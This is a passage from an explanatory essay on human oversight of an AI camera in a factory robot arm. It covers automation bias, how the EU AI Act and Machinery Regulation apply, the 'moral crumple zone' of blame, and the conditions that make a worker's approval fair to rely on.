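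The workplace also contributes to automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the act for dividing responsibility unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, and for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the company that built the connector arm can explain the camera's limits, but the factory sets the line's speed.

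Whether Article 14 applies to a robot depends on an amendment that the EU adopted on 8 July 2026. The amending regulation, which EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, publishes in full, postponed the high-risk rules and moved machinery into a separate part of the act. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to AI in a robot. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. The timetable is now:

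| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk rules for worker monitoring, including Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 |
| New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |

The date for the Machinery Regulation comes from a timetable by the trade association AREA (2026). The other future dates are in the amending regulation. A monitoring system that a private factory puts into service before 2 December 2027 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly.

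Oversight rules could therefore apply to an AI system that monitors the worker eight months before they apply to one that controls the robot's safety. They may not apply at all to the connector arm's camera, because it checks product quality and does not protect anyone from injury.

The Machinery Regulation also has requirements that apply to machines without AI. Manufacturers must keep operators' fatigue and psychological stress to a minimum. They must also consider principles such as avoiding a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. A station where someone must watch a nearly faultless robot arm all day fits poorly with these principles, as does one where requests arrive faster than the worker can comfortably answer them.

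### Who is responsible for an approved joint

Suppose a customer returns a unit with a loose connector, and the record shows that the worker approved it. The worker may have had a few seconds to judge a joint that looked sound. But only the worker's name is on the record, not that of the engineer who left the camera set up for the old coating or the manager who set the output target.

A person near an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A formal approval makes the person easier to blame because it looks like a free and informed decision. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once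 someone is checking it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how unevenly legal responsibility can fall. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision and its failure to guard against drivers' complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver was partly to blame for neglecting a clear duty, but the company had given one person a long, monotonous monitoring task without doing enough to keep them attentive.

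In research that EU-OSHA summarises, users blamed a robot more, and other people less, when errors occurred. This may not apply to a manager with a log of approvals, because the log links each error to an employee.

The main reply to Elish's argument is that people check better when they have to answer for the result, as they did in the earlier experiment with individual feedback. If no one is named as responsible for a check, everyone can assume that someone else did it properly.

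Accountability can improve only what a person can control. The people who checked circuit boards after a robot already felt responsible, yet they still missed defects, and punishing them would not have shown them what they had overlooked. Punishment can also encourage defensive decisions. If workers are punished for passing bad joints but not for rejecting sound ones, their safest choice is to reject every doubtful unit, whatever that costs the factory.

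A single error is also weak evidence of how carefully someone works. Suppose the station requests 91 visual checks during a shift of glossy connectors, and about nine of the joints checked are bad. A careful worker who catches 85% of the bad joints will still approve one or two. Over five shifts, that worker will approve about seven bad joints, while someone who approves everything will approve about 45. These totals clearly distinguish the two workers, but a single returned unit could have come from either.

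It is fairer to hold the worker responsible for carrying out the check than for the condition of every joint they pass. They can answer for whether they took both readings and reported a broken gauge. Engineers should answer for the camera, and managers for deciding to keep running a batch the camera cannot assess.

### What makes an approval fair to rely on

Even this limited responsibility is fair only if the worker had a real chance to do the check and to say no. Four conditions matter most:

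| Condition | What it means at the connector station | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The arm waits for the readings, and the output target allows for checks | Workers have to skip measurements to meet the target |
| Information | The worker knows about the glossy coating and has a working gauge | The arm's own photograph is the only evidence |
| Authority to refuse | The worker can reject a unit or send it to the tray without permission | Pressing "Confirm" is the only way to restart the line |
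| No penalty for stopping | Pay and appraisals ignore stops that the worker makes in good faith | People who stop the line lose a bonus |

The output target is the easiest of these to overlook. If it stays at 400 units, a worker who properly answers 91 requests in a shift will fall about 26 units short, and a bonus for reaching the target would reward careless checks.

The AI Act supports only some of these conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 14 covers information and the ability to override or stop the system. Article 26 requires employers using these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. Neither article has rules on output targets or bonuses, so workers would need to settle those with the employer, for example through a collective agreement.

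For each unit, the record should also show the conditions of the decision, including the gauge readings, the evidence on the screen, the time available and any earlier warning about the batch.

A fuller record protects workers from unfair blame, but it gives the employer more data about them. The factory can reduce this conflict by keeping each unit's record for as long as a customer might return the unit, and deleting data on workers' gaze and pauses after the shift. It could also require a worker representative to be present whenever a manager looks up who approved a faulty unit.
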